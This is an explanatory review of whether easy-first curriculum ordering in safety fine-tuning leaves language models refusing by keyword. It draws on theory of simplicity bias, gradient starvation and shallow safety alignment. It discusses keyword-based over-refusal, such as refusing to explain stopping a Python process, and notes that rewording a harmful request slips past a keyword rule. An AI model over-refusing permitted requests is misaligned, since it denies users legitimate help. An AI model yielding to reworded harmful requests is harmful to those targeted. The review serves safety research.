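# Whether easy-first safety training makes language models refuse by keyword

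## Refusal training, keyword shortcuts and the question of order

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text. After this stage alone, it will often comply with a request for help with a crime. Developers then train it on example prompts paired with suitable responses. Some of the harmful prompts are blatant and full of words like "bomb" or "steal", while others use only ordinary words and are harmful because of what the person wants to do.

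Developers also choose the order of the examples. A curriculum orders them by difficulty, usually from easy to hard, and the blatant prompts seem like the natural easy ones. On one view, the model learns from the blatant prompts to refuse based on keywords, and the subtler examples that follow fail to correct this. On another, starting with easy examples prepares the model for harder cases and makes its refusals more reliable. A third view is that order matters much less than what the data contain.

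### How refusal training works

A refusal-training set pairs harmful prompts with refusals and ordinary prompts with answers. It needs both because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) write the loss (the number that training reduces) as a weighted sum, with a weight of α on the refusals and 1 − α on the answers. A larger α makes the model harder to misuse but may make it worse at ordinary tasks.

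Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate a given response. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $r$, *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) gives the standard loss as

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)} \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_{<i})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to every token of the target. For a harmful prompt the target is a refusal, and for an ordinary prompt it is a helpful answer. Nothing in the formula depends on why the model refuses. A model that tracks intent and a model that reacts to the word "bomb" have the same loss if they assign the same probabilities.

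Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on pairs of responses to one prompt. In safety training, as Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) set it up in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the preferred response $y^+$ is safe and the rejected response $y^-$ is unsafe:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

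Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model after SFT. Each logarithm measures how much more likely training has made that response. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference copy. The loss falls as training makes the safe response more likely relative to the unsafe one.

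Rafailov and colleagues also worked out that a pair contributes heavily to an update when the model still ranks it the wrong way round, and little when the model already ranks it correctly. This matters for the order of training because, if a crude rule is enough to rank the blatant pairs correctly, those pairs soon stop pushing the model toward a better rule. The general form of this effect is known as gradient starvation.

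### The keyword shortcut

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. In the standard example, from image recognition, photographs of waterbirds mostly have water in the background, so a network can learn to sort waterbirds from landbirds by the background, and then it fails on a landbird in front of a lake. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes the correlation, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. It also separates correlations that hold in the world from those that come from how someone collected the data.

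People who ask for help with violence use violent words more often than people who ask for recipes, and safety datasets may exaggerate this pattern by leaving out innocent uses of those words. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) suspected in *XSTest* that this had happened with Meta's Llama 2 models. If "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe prompts during safety training, the models could have done well by refusing any prompt that contained the word. The researchers could not check this because Meta had not published the data.

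Four prompts show what such a rule does. "How to kill a Python process", adapted from an example in XSTest, is a routine question about stopping a computer program.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Alarming word? | Right response | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a person | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuses: right |
| How to bake bread | No | No | Answer | Answers: right |
| How to kill a Python process | No | Yes | Answer | Refuses: wrong |
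| How to get a confused relative to sign away her house | Yes | No | Refuse | Answers: wrong |

The keyword rule gets two of the four prompts right. It over-refuses by rejecting the Python question, and it wrongly answers the question about the relative. The second error is the one that matters for safety, and it means that someone can get past the rule by rewording a harmful request. Making the rule more cautious across the board would not fix this. Neither the question about the relative nor the bread recipe contains an alarming word, so a rule that depends only on such words cannot refuse the first without also refusing the second.

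In training, the rule can look much better than two out of four. Suppose half of an imaginary set of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and an alarming word appears in 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. The keyword rule is right on 950 of them. If the prompts whose wording matches their label come first, the rule makes no mistakes until the last 50. The worry about easy-first training is based on this situation.

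To test real models, Röttger and colleagues built XSTest from 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful counterparts made with small edits. They call refusal based on words "lexical overfitting". All of the prompts contain safety-related words or phrases, so the test covers the rows of the table about killing but not harmful requests in plain language. A model could do well on it and still answer the question about the relative. The words that set off a refusal also need not be alarming. Xue and colleagues point out that when a model is trained to refuse a prompt that begins "Can you help me create" and asks for a fake testimonial video, it can also come to link refusal with asking for help and making videos. They call these cues refusal triggers.

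The shortcuts survey gives several reasons why a model would rely on words when it could also learn intent. Labels alone do not specify how to solve a task, networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that fits (simplicity bias), and a clean spurious cue can predict the label better than a noisy relevant one.

### Shallow reading and shallow safety

The word "shallow" causes some confusion in this literature. A keyword shortcut is a shallow reading of the prompt, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) uses "shallow safety alignment" to mean that training changes the model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens of its response.

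Qi and colleagues took base models, which have had no safety training, and made each response open with a stock refusal phrase. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the harmful response rate of Llama-2-7B fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with the opening "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". So safety training can get most of its visible effect by making one short phrase more likely, because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. They also compared safety-trained models with their base versions token by token along harmful answers, and found that the two differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports a similar pattern for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where 478 of the 480 responses that contained refusal words had them within the first five tokens.

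Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace this to the SFT and DPO losses. They prove that if the base model, given the start of a refusal, assigns the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of that prediction is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. Nearly all of the training signal therefore comes from the opening tokens. When they measured these probabilities in two Llama models, they found a sharp rise after the opening, but to a level well below the near-certainty the proof assumes, so the result is better read as a tendency than as a strict rule.

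A model can have either fault without the other. It could judge intent perfectly but express that judgment only in its first five tokens, or it could refuse at the word "kill" and still be able to return to that refusal later in the response. An experiment by Xue and colleagues produced something close to the second case. They trained Llama 2 on refusals that follow a brief compliant opening, a technique meant to make refusal go deeper than the first tokens. They then tested it on harmless versions of its training prompts, such as a request about legally getting documents out of an office filing cabinet. The model refused 22.2% of these before the training, 94.7% after training on refusals alone, and 66.9% after training in which ordinary answers carried most of the weight (α = 0.2).

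*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes another way to move the effect of training past the opening tokens, which is to have the model write an assessment of the request before it decides. The decision then comes later in the response, but the assessment could still rest on the request's wording rather than its intent. Keyword-based refusal and safety training that mainly affects the opening tokens may still share causes, since *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that formulaic openings in the training responses can make a model more sensitive to surface cues in the prompt.

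The same distinction applies to evidence about training order. Kumar and colleagues report that their easy-first curriculum extends safety beyond the first few tokens. This is an improvement in depth, but it does not show that the model has stopped refusing by keyword.

### What counts as an easy example

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) formalized the idea of a curriculum, building on work from the early 1990s about "starting small". Each training example gets a weight between 0 and 1. The weights favor easy examples at first and can only rise, the variety of the data (its entropy) must grow, and every example ends with a weight of 1. In one experiment, a network learning to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart did best when it spent the first half of its training time on the special cases of squares, circles and equilateral triangles.

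The definition doesn't specify what makes an example easy, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and their choices do not automatically apply to refusals. In an experiment with a simple linear classifier, their easiest examples were the ones with every irrelevant input set to zero. Sorting refusal data by wording does nearly the opposite, because the easy examples are those in which an irrelevant input, the alarming word, agrees with the right answer.

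Researchers who train models to refuse have used "easy" in at least three ways. The worry that models learn to refuse by keyword concerns prompts whose wording makes the harm obvious, and a person can judge whether it does without running a model.

Kumar and colleagues instead call a prompt easy if the model already handles it safely. They let the model answer once, convert its answer and the two reference responses into numerical vectors that represent meaning, and compute

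$$m = \cos(\text{own answer}, \text{safe response}) - \cos(\text{own answer}, \text{unsafe response})$$

where the cosine measures similarity. A high $m$ means easy.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) count a prompt as easy if it rarely draws a harmful answer. They sample 64 answers to each prompt and calculate the share that at least two of three automated judges label harmful.

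These measures can rank the same prompt very differently. Kumar and colleagues start from models whose built-in refusals someone has stripped out. Such a model may simply answer a blatant request, which makes the prompt easy by its wording and hard by the margin $m$. Gupta and colleagues start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuses a good deal, and give it 5,000 harmful prompts in disguise. By wording, these are hard. Yet 2,607 of them never drew a harmful answer in 64 tries, which puts them at the easiest end of the sampling measure. (They dropped these prompts from training, since there was no failure to learn from.)

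Studies of curricula outside safety suggest that such mismatches are normal. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) found correlations close to zero between surface measures, such as sentence length and word rarity, and how hard each example in a sentence-understanding dataset was for three language models. The paper did not measure alarming vocabulary, so its result applies only loosely to refusals. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 107 curricula, concludes that studies labelled "curriculum learning" often test different things and are not comparable. A finding that "easy-first helps" therefore counts against the worry about refusal by keyword only if the easy examples were the ones with telltale wording.

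### Three claims about order

The suspicion that easy-first training fixes keyword refusal in place combines three claims:

1. The model learns the keyword rule first, before it learns to respond to intent.
2. The rule survives the hard examples that come later.
3. The order of the data is what makes it survive. The same examples in random order would have left a weaker rule.

The view that easy-first order locks in the habit of refusing by keyword depends on three claims: the model learns the keyword rule first, the rule survives, and the order of training is the reason. Someone who thinks the content of the data matters more can accept the first two claims and reject only the third.

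To test whether a model learns the keyword rule first, researchers can save copies of the model during training and try each on contrast pairs, which are requests that share their wording but differ in whether they are harmful. The model might well learn the rule first in shuffled training too, because the rule is easy to learn. To test whether the rule survives the hard examples, researchers can repeat the test after the model has trained on them. If the rule does survive, that would not show that the easy-first order is responsible, since a set with 50 exceptions in 1,000 examples may contain too few to dislodge the rule in any order.

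Testing the claim about order, called entrenchment, requires a shuffled control with identical examples and an equal amount of training. Comparisons that look similar often lack such a control. For instance, Gupta and colleagues compare a model trained on the hardest half of their prompts with one trained on a random half. The two models saw different prompts, so the comparison measures the effect of prompt selection.

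Even in a properly controlled comparison, the results could depend on which "easy-first" schedule is used. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, easy examples stay in the mix to the end, so blatant prompts would keep reinforcing the keyword rule as exceptions are added. Kumar and colleagues' main method splits the data into three buckets of increasing difficulty and trains on each in turn, so the easiest third is dropped after the first stage. If the data were sorted by wording, the last stage could consist almost entirely of prompts on which the keyword rule fails.

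## The case that easy-first training locks in keyword refusal

The worry about easy-first training comes from what a model can and cannot learn from blatant prompts. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. In blatant prompts, wording and intent always agree, so a rule about words fits them as well as a rule about intent.
2. When two rules fit equally well, a neural network picks up the simpler one, which here is the rule about words.
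3. With that rule, the network gets the blatant prompts right with high confidence, and the loss falls to nearly zero.
4. Training changes a network in proportion to its errors. With almost no errors left, almost nothing pushes the network to learn intent. The subtle prompts then reach a model with a strong keyword rule and a weak grasp of what people want.

Steps 2 to 4 have good support, though mostly from small networks and image data. It is less clear that they lead to entrenchment, because training eventually includes the subtle prompts, which the keyword rule gets wrong.

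### Why a network would settle for the keyword

Simplicity bias can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses artificial datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly, but some require a more complicated rule. For the simple feature, a single cutoff separates positive examples from negative ones. For a complex feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so a network needs four cutoffs.

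To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled some of them in the test data so that they no longer predicted the label. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the network to guessing, but scrambling all the complex features did not affect its accuracy or confidence, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. Networks trained on data without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were capable of learning the complex ones.

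They also tried a simple feature that was only 95% predictive, alongside complex features (now with seven bands) that were 100% predictive. The networks still relied only on the simple feature. They scored about 95% on new examples but between 98% and 100% on their training examples, so they had apparently memorized most of the training examples that the simple feature couldn't predict instead of learning to use the complex features. A language model might likewise get the few subtle prompts in its training set right without learning to judge intent in general. The analogy is imperfect because the simple feature carried no information about the examples it couldn't predict, while an alarming word in a harmless prompt wrongly suggests that the prompt is harmful.

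Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more general result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If features are independent within each class and a straight cutoff on one feature separates the two classes, the trained network relies on that feature alone, no matter how many complex ones are available. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) extends the theory of simplicity bias to transformers, the type of network behind language models. The bias also depends on design choices, such as the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit). In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing this function changed how much a network relied on simple versus complex image features, though with enough training the network again relied mainly on the simple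 ones.

These results don't establish whether words are the simpler feature for a language model. The networks in these proofs start from random weights, while refusal training starts from a model that was trained on a vast amount of text and may already represent what people want. Morwani and colleagues point out that such models learn rich features, but further training on a narrow dataset may not use all of them. Studies that track models during safety training provide more direct evidence.

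### How the training signal runs out

The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a standard dataset, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. It got 100% of the altered test pictures right but only 43.2% of the originals, which is worse than guessing. Whiskers and ears were still visible in the training pictures, but the network could tell the animals apart by brightness alone.

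They also worked out how large the effect can be in a simplified network. Suppose that every example of a class contains one telltale feature, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contains a second feature that is just as reliable. Training stops once the network is at least $1-\delta$ confident on every example. Its confidence on an example that contains only the second feature is then at most

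$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

If the second feature appears in a tenth of the examples and training continues to 99.99% confidence, this limit is 72%. A blatant prompt that also states its purpose clearly is similar, because the model can refuse it based on the word alone.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the effect a formal definition. They write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the strengths of two features in the training data, and $z_2^*$ for how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

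$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Making feature 1 stronger weakens the network's response to feature 2. They proved that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features overlap slightly across the examples. The proof covers two-class problems and uses a linearized network, an approximation for networks so wide that training barely changes their internal features.

In one of their experiments, an ordinary network learned to sort photographs of celebrities into blond and dark-haired, with blond men making up only 0.85% of the training set. Its average accuracy was 94.6%, but its accuracy on the worst group, blond men, was only 40.4%. The researchers then added a penalty on extreme outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that its errors vanish. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%. This is good evidence that overconfidence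 on the easy cases was part of the problem, although the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each hair color.

A similar test with colored digits is harder to interpret. Color matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, and a network trained the ordinary way was right only 23.7% of the time when that relationship was reversed. The penalty raised accuracy to 68.4%. However, 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so color predicted the training labels better than the digits' shapes did. A network could have favored color for that reason alone.

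### A theorem about a shortcut and a harder rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give the most complete theoretical result so far in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of training on small random batches. Each example in their model is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither number is informative without the other, much as "sign", "house" and "confused" are innocent words that can together form a harmful request. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

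Training goes through three phases. The first is very short and lines up the network's two layers so that they reinforce each other on the shortcut. In the second, the shortcut and the XOR feature grow exponentially at similar rates, but the XOR feature starts much smaller, and by the end of the phase the network's predictions depend entirely on the shortcut. The third phase takes up most of the training. The network is now so confident on the examples where the shortcut works that the XOR feature's growth rate is multiplied by about $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, where $\bar\gamma$ measures that confidence.

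After roughly as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, the result is

$$\text{accuracy where the shortcut works} \ge 1-d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy where it fails} \le d^{-C}$$

with high probability, for some large constant $C$. For large $d$, the network is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second.

The theorem applies to a two-layer network that starts from small random weights and trains on fresh examples in large batches. Its most restrictive condition is that $\lambda$ must be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so exceptions must become vanishingly rare as $d$ grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar held $\lambda$ at a large enough constant in simulations, the shortcut grew and then shrank, and the network still learned XOR, though it kept the shortcut in a separate group of units.

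For an idealized single unit, they calculated that the XOR feature then grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.014 when 0.1% are, so the model initially learns the harder rule about 20 times more slowly in the second case.

A stage made up only of blatant prompts is the extreme case of this setting, with $\lambda$ at zero. The theorem therefore supports the view that a network relies on the keyword after such a stage. It doesn't cover a mix that changes partway through training, because $\lambda$ stays fixed. Shah and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation, because the networks trained on one fixed dataset with simple and complex features side by side.

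### What happens when the hard examples arrive

A model with only two weights is enough to follow the argument past this point. Let $k$ be +1 if a prompt contains an alarming word and −1 if it does not, and let $s$ be +1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The refusal score is

$$z = 2ak + bs$$

and the model refuses with probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training sets the weights $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. The factor of 2 makes the keyword the stronger cue. With the usual logistic loss, the size of each update is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong response.

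On blatant prompts, $k$ and $s$ are equal, so every update raises $a$ by twice as much as $b$. Suppose that training stops at $a = 2$ and $b = 1$:

| Prompt | $k$ | $s$ | Score | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a person | +1 | +1 | 5 | 99.3% |
| How to bake bread | −1 | −1 | −5 | 0.7% |
| How to kill a Python process | +1 | −1 | 3 | 95% |
| How to get a confused relative to sign away her house | −1 | +1 | −3 | 5% |

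The model is nearly perfect on the blatant prompts and wrong on the other two, as the argument predicts. Little training signal remains. With a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.1, the model reaches this point in about 300 steps. Raising $b$ from 1 to 2 with more blatant prompts would take about 44,000 more.

But suppose the model then starts training on prompts like the last two, whose wording conflicts with their intent. It gives the wrong response a probability of 0.953 on each of these, compared with 0.0067 on a blatant prompt, so a conflicting prompt has about 140 times the error signal. Gradient starvation affects examples that the model already gets right, so it doesn't apply to these. Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018) proved a related result for linear regression in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*. They showed that, among equally difficult examples, training converges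 faster on those with a higher current loss.

Each update on a conflicting prompt lowers $a$ by twice as much as it raises $b$. Training only on these prompts brings their scores to zero at $a = 0.8$ and $b = 1.6$. This takes about eight steps at the same learning rate and undoes much of what the model learned in 300 steps, but the model still responds correctly to a blatant prompt 96% of the time. If training continues to $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, the keyword has no influence.

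All four steps of the argument hold in this model, but enough examples that contradict the keyword rule still override it quickly.

### The convexity objection

There is a more general reason to doubt that order matters in a model like this. The logistic loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. With regularization (a small penalty on large weights), it has exactly one lowest point, whose position depends on the mix of examples and the size of the penalty. Training that runs long enough on the same final mix ends there whatever came before. If 5% of the prompts are conflicting and the penalty is $0.005(a^2+b^2)$, the lowest point is at about $a = 0.73$ and $b = 2.67$. A weak keyword rule remains, and the model gives the right response to a conflicting prompt 77% of the time.

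Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) made the same point about training in stages in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*. If a convex model trains to completion on one slice of the data after another, it ends up at a point determined by the last slice, "with no memory of the progress made at intermediate steps". When their model saw each example only once, starting with easy examples sped up learning but made little difference to where it ended up.

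Training in separate stages can reverse the expected effect. If the last stage of training the two-weight model contains only conflicting prompts, as in easy-first training, the loss is lowest at a negative $a$, and the model learns to answer *because* a prompt contains an alarming word. If the last stage contains only blatant prompts, as in hard-first training, the model ends with a strong rule of refusing by keyword.

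The objection also applies to Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem. Their linearized network has a convex loss, and they define starvation at the minimum of that loss, so the theorem describes how one feature can crowd out another whatever the order of the training examples. It cannot explain why easy-first training would be worse than shuffling.

Training a language model is not a convex problem, and training usually stops well before it reaches a minimum, so none of this rules out an effect of order. But it does mean that entrenchment would need a further cause. There are at least four candidates: a falling learning rate, too few hard examples, non-convex learning, and the model losing its ability to learn.

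### What could make the keyword rule last

**A falling learning rate.** Developers often lower the learning rate toward zero during training, so later examples change the model less. The table shows the effect on the two-weight model when it trains once through 950 blatant and 50 conflicting prompts, one at a time. Each entry is the probability of the right response to a conflicting prompt at the end of training, and the total amount of learning is the same in both columns.

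| Order | Constant rate (0.01) | Rate falling from 0.02 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-first | 41% | 10% |
| Shuffled | 30% | 30% |
| Hard-first | 16% | 22% |

Easy-first training does best with a constant learning rate, because the most recent examples have the most influence, but it does worst when the rate falls. The 50 conflicting prompts make up 5% of the data, but they come at the end, when the falling rate is lowest, so they account for only 0.25% of the total learning. The learning-rate schedule alone causes entrenchment in this convex model.

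None of the theorems above includes a falling learning rate. Yet a falling rate is probably the simplest way for easy-first training to lock in keyword refusal, and also the easiest to fix, since developers could raise the rate again when the hard examples arrive. It also makes experiments harder to interpret. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes the related criticism that studies of curricula rarely separate the effect of order from the state of the optimizer, such as momentum left over from earlier examples.

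LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem gives the clearest support for the idea that models learn a keyword rule because they see too few hard examples. Shah and colleagues' networks also relied on a 95% reliable feature even though better ones were available. But both results come from training on a fixed mix, so they suggest that a keyword rule would also survive if the examples were shuffled. Scarcity would help easy-first training lock in the rule only if it made the order of examples matter more, for instance because a few hard examples have so little influence at the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

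The proofs by Shah, Morwani, LaBonte and their colleagues all involve networks whose loss is not convex, so the objection above does not apply to them directly. LaBonte and Muthukumar's equations suggest one way that an easy stage could do harm. The XOR feature grows in proportion to its current size, so if it is still tiny when the hard examples arrive, it grows slowly at first. With exponential growth, though, starting 100 times smaller delays the feature by only about 4.6 times the time it takes to grow by a factor of $e$ (roughly 2.7). The easy stage therefore seems to delay learning the feature rather than prevent it, unless training ends or the learning rate drops too far in the meantime.

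Training order could have a more lasting effect if the loss ties each stage to the one before. Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the weights learned in the previous stage, and order then affected the final result even in their convex model. Easy-first order improved performance because the easy examples had less irrelevant variation, which helped the model learn the right rule. DPO similarly ties the model to a reference copy. If developers used the model from the blatant stage as the reference for the next stage, the loss would tend to preserve whatever that model had learned, including a keyword rule.

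A long easy stage might make the model less able to learn later by damaging the features it needs. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied small networks on XOR-like data. They concluded that simplicity bias gets stronger late in training and that the network "forgets all features except those learned at the beginning of training". The result depends on an assumption about how a four-unit network behaves in the long run, which they checked by simulation.

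They then trained a larger network on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, where the digit always indicated what was in the photograph. At various points in training, they froze the network and fitted a simple classifier to its internal features, using new images with random pairings. The classifier's accuracy on the photographs peaked at about 45%, while a network trained on photographs alone reaches about 90%. Accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between the 64th and 256th passes through the data.

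The network had not erased the information, but the useful features had become faint next to the digit. A classifier allowed to use very large weights lost no accuracy, though its weights were about 50 times larger. This is the best support in the theoretical literature for the idea that the length of the easy stage matters, and it suggests keeping that stage short. But Tsoy and Konstantinov tested frozen features, while later refusal training can change the whole network and might strengthen the faint features again. Experiments on primacy bias, in which networks keep training on new data, test that possibility more directly.

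### A direct test in small networks

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, compared all three orders, using the same total number of each kind of example in each order. The task was to sort eight drawings of bugs into two groups. One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the bugs and the wrong answer for the other two, the exceptions. In the easy-first order, the share of exceptions rose from zero in the first of five blocks to half in the last. The shuffled order kept the share at a quarter throughout, and the hard-first order started with many exceptions and ended with none.

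The researchers began with a concern similar to the one about refusals. When a network discards a feature early, that feature produces almost no activity, so the gradients that could bring it back are weak. But the easy-first order worked best. By the end of training, 51.4% of the easy-first networks followed the rule and its exceptions, compared with 41.3% of the shuffled and 29.2% of the hard-first networks. Another 19.4% of the easy-first networks followed only the simple rule, compared with 39.7% of the shuffled and 58.3% of the hard-first networks. The 207 people who did the same task showed the same ranking. Easy-first networks also did better than shuffled ones on the exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that the researchers tried.

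This counts against the idea that learning a simple rule first is enough to lock it in, even in a non-convex network. It is weaker evidence about refusal training, because these networks had 32 hidden units and were trained repeatedly on the same two exceptions, whereas a language model may be trained on each hard prompt only once or twice. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested language models on synthetic reasoning tasks and found no consistent advantage for easy-first over random order in either SFT or reinforcement learning.

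Rubruck and colleagues attribute the benefit to gradually adding exceptions, which they say helps a network recover features it had discarded. A simpler explanation is that the easy-first networks saw most of the exceptions last. The two-weight model has no discarded features to recover, yet it produces the same ranking at a constant learning rate (41%, 30% and 16%). Repeating the experiment with a learning rate that falls to zero would help separate the two explanations.

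## The case that easy-first training makes refusal more robust

People who favor easy-first training think that once a model has learned from clear cases to refuse harmful requests, it can use the rest of its training to learn where the boundary lies. In their view, a keyword rule that the model picks up along the way is a first approximation that harder examples correct.

The main evidence about refusal comes from Kumar and colleagues, whose full easy-first method cut the average harmful response rate on unfamiliar benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%. Some of that improvement seems to come from training on easy prompts first. But the easy prompts were not necessarily those with alarming words, and a model can give fewer harmful answers while still refusing by keyword.

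### When curricula help

Theory supports the easy-first view under certain conditions. Saglietti and colleagues studied a model in which the easy examples have little irrelevant variation. They found that starting with easy examples helps most when few inputs matter to the correct label. When most inputs matter, splitting the data into stages can do more harm than good, because each stage contains less information. Saglietti and colleagues point to a similar pattern in an experiment by Harold Pashler and Michael Mozer, who taught volunteers to tell two kinds of cartoon creature apart. Starting with easy examples helped a lot when three quarters of the creatures' features were irrelevant, but not when all of them mattered.

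Requests to a chatbot seem to suit the theory because they vary in topic, tone, length and format, none of which determines whether a request is harmful. But the theory's easy examples keep irrelevant wording constant, and blatantly harmful prompts do not. A contrast pair, meaning two prompts with nearly the same wording of which only one is harmful, would be closer to an easy example in the theory's sense.

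The effect of training order also depends on the network's initial weights. When Saglietti and colleagues made these large, hard-first order did best. Easy-first order was ahead during the easy stage but fell behind once training moved to the hard examples. They treat this as a sign of badly chosen settings, which is fair for a network that starts from random weights. But a language model starts refusal training with whatever weights its earlier training produced.

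Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the best difficulty schedule for the same kind of network instead of comparing a few preset ones. They found that going from easy to hard and back to easy can be best, but that plain easy-first order is best when the learning rate is tuned as well. This agrees with the two-weight model above, where the learning-rate schedule determined whether easy-first training did best or worst.

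Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers for *When Do Curricula Work?*, the largest test of curricula outside language. They tried 180 schedules with each of three orders and found no significant benefit from any order in standard training of 35,200 steps. Easy-first order helped when they cut training to 1,760 or 352 steps and when they added wrong labels to the data, but hard-first order didn't help in either case.

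Refusal training often resembles the two cases where easy-first order helped. It is short compared with the training that precedes it, and its labels can be very unreliable, as Kumar and colleagues found when they checked two popular datasets. So a null result from standard image training is weak evidence against easy-first refusal training.

Wu and colleagues also ran a control that studies of language models often leave out: they grew the training set as in a curriculum but added the examples in random order. In standard training, random order did as well as easy-first order or better, so whatever small benefit the curricula had came from the growing dataset and not from the sorting.

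Recent findings on training order are mixed. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) compares easy-first training with a fixed mix that gives each difficulty level the same total exposure. Easy-first training did better on the hardest levels, hard-first training often did worse, and the same easy-first path could help or hurt depending on its pace. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) covers models that improve by training repeatedly on their own successful answers. It gives conditions under which easy-first order raises the guaranteed minimum performance, and its experiments on mathematical reasoning agree with the theory.

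In contrast to these results, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* found no effect of training order on deductive reasoning. It suggests that order should matter less if models learn surface patterns instead of the underlying rules. If that is right, a model might refuse by keyword after training in any order, so finding no effect of order would not rule out keyword refusal.

### Competence-based sampling

Kumar and colleagues' method borrows from machine translation. In *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019) rank all training examples by difficulty and at step $t$ train the model only on examples drawn from the easiest fraction, $c(t)$. They call this fraction the model's competence, although it follows a fixed schedule regardless of how well the model performs.

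As the pool grows, each new example becomes less likely to come up. Platanios and colleagues therefore add examples more slowly over time, at a rate inversely proportional to the size of the pool, $dc/dt = P/c$ for a constant $P$. Solving this gives

$$c(t)^2 = c_0^2 + (1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} \qquad \text{for } 0 \le t \le T$$

where $c_0$ is the starting fraction and $T$ is the step at which the pool contains everything. With $c_0 = 0.01$, the value in both papers, training starts on the easiest 1% of the data and has access to half of it about a quarter of the way to $T$.

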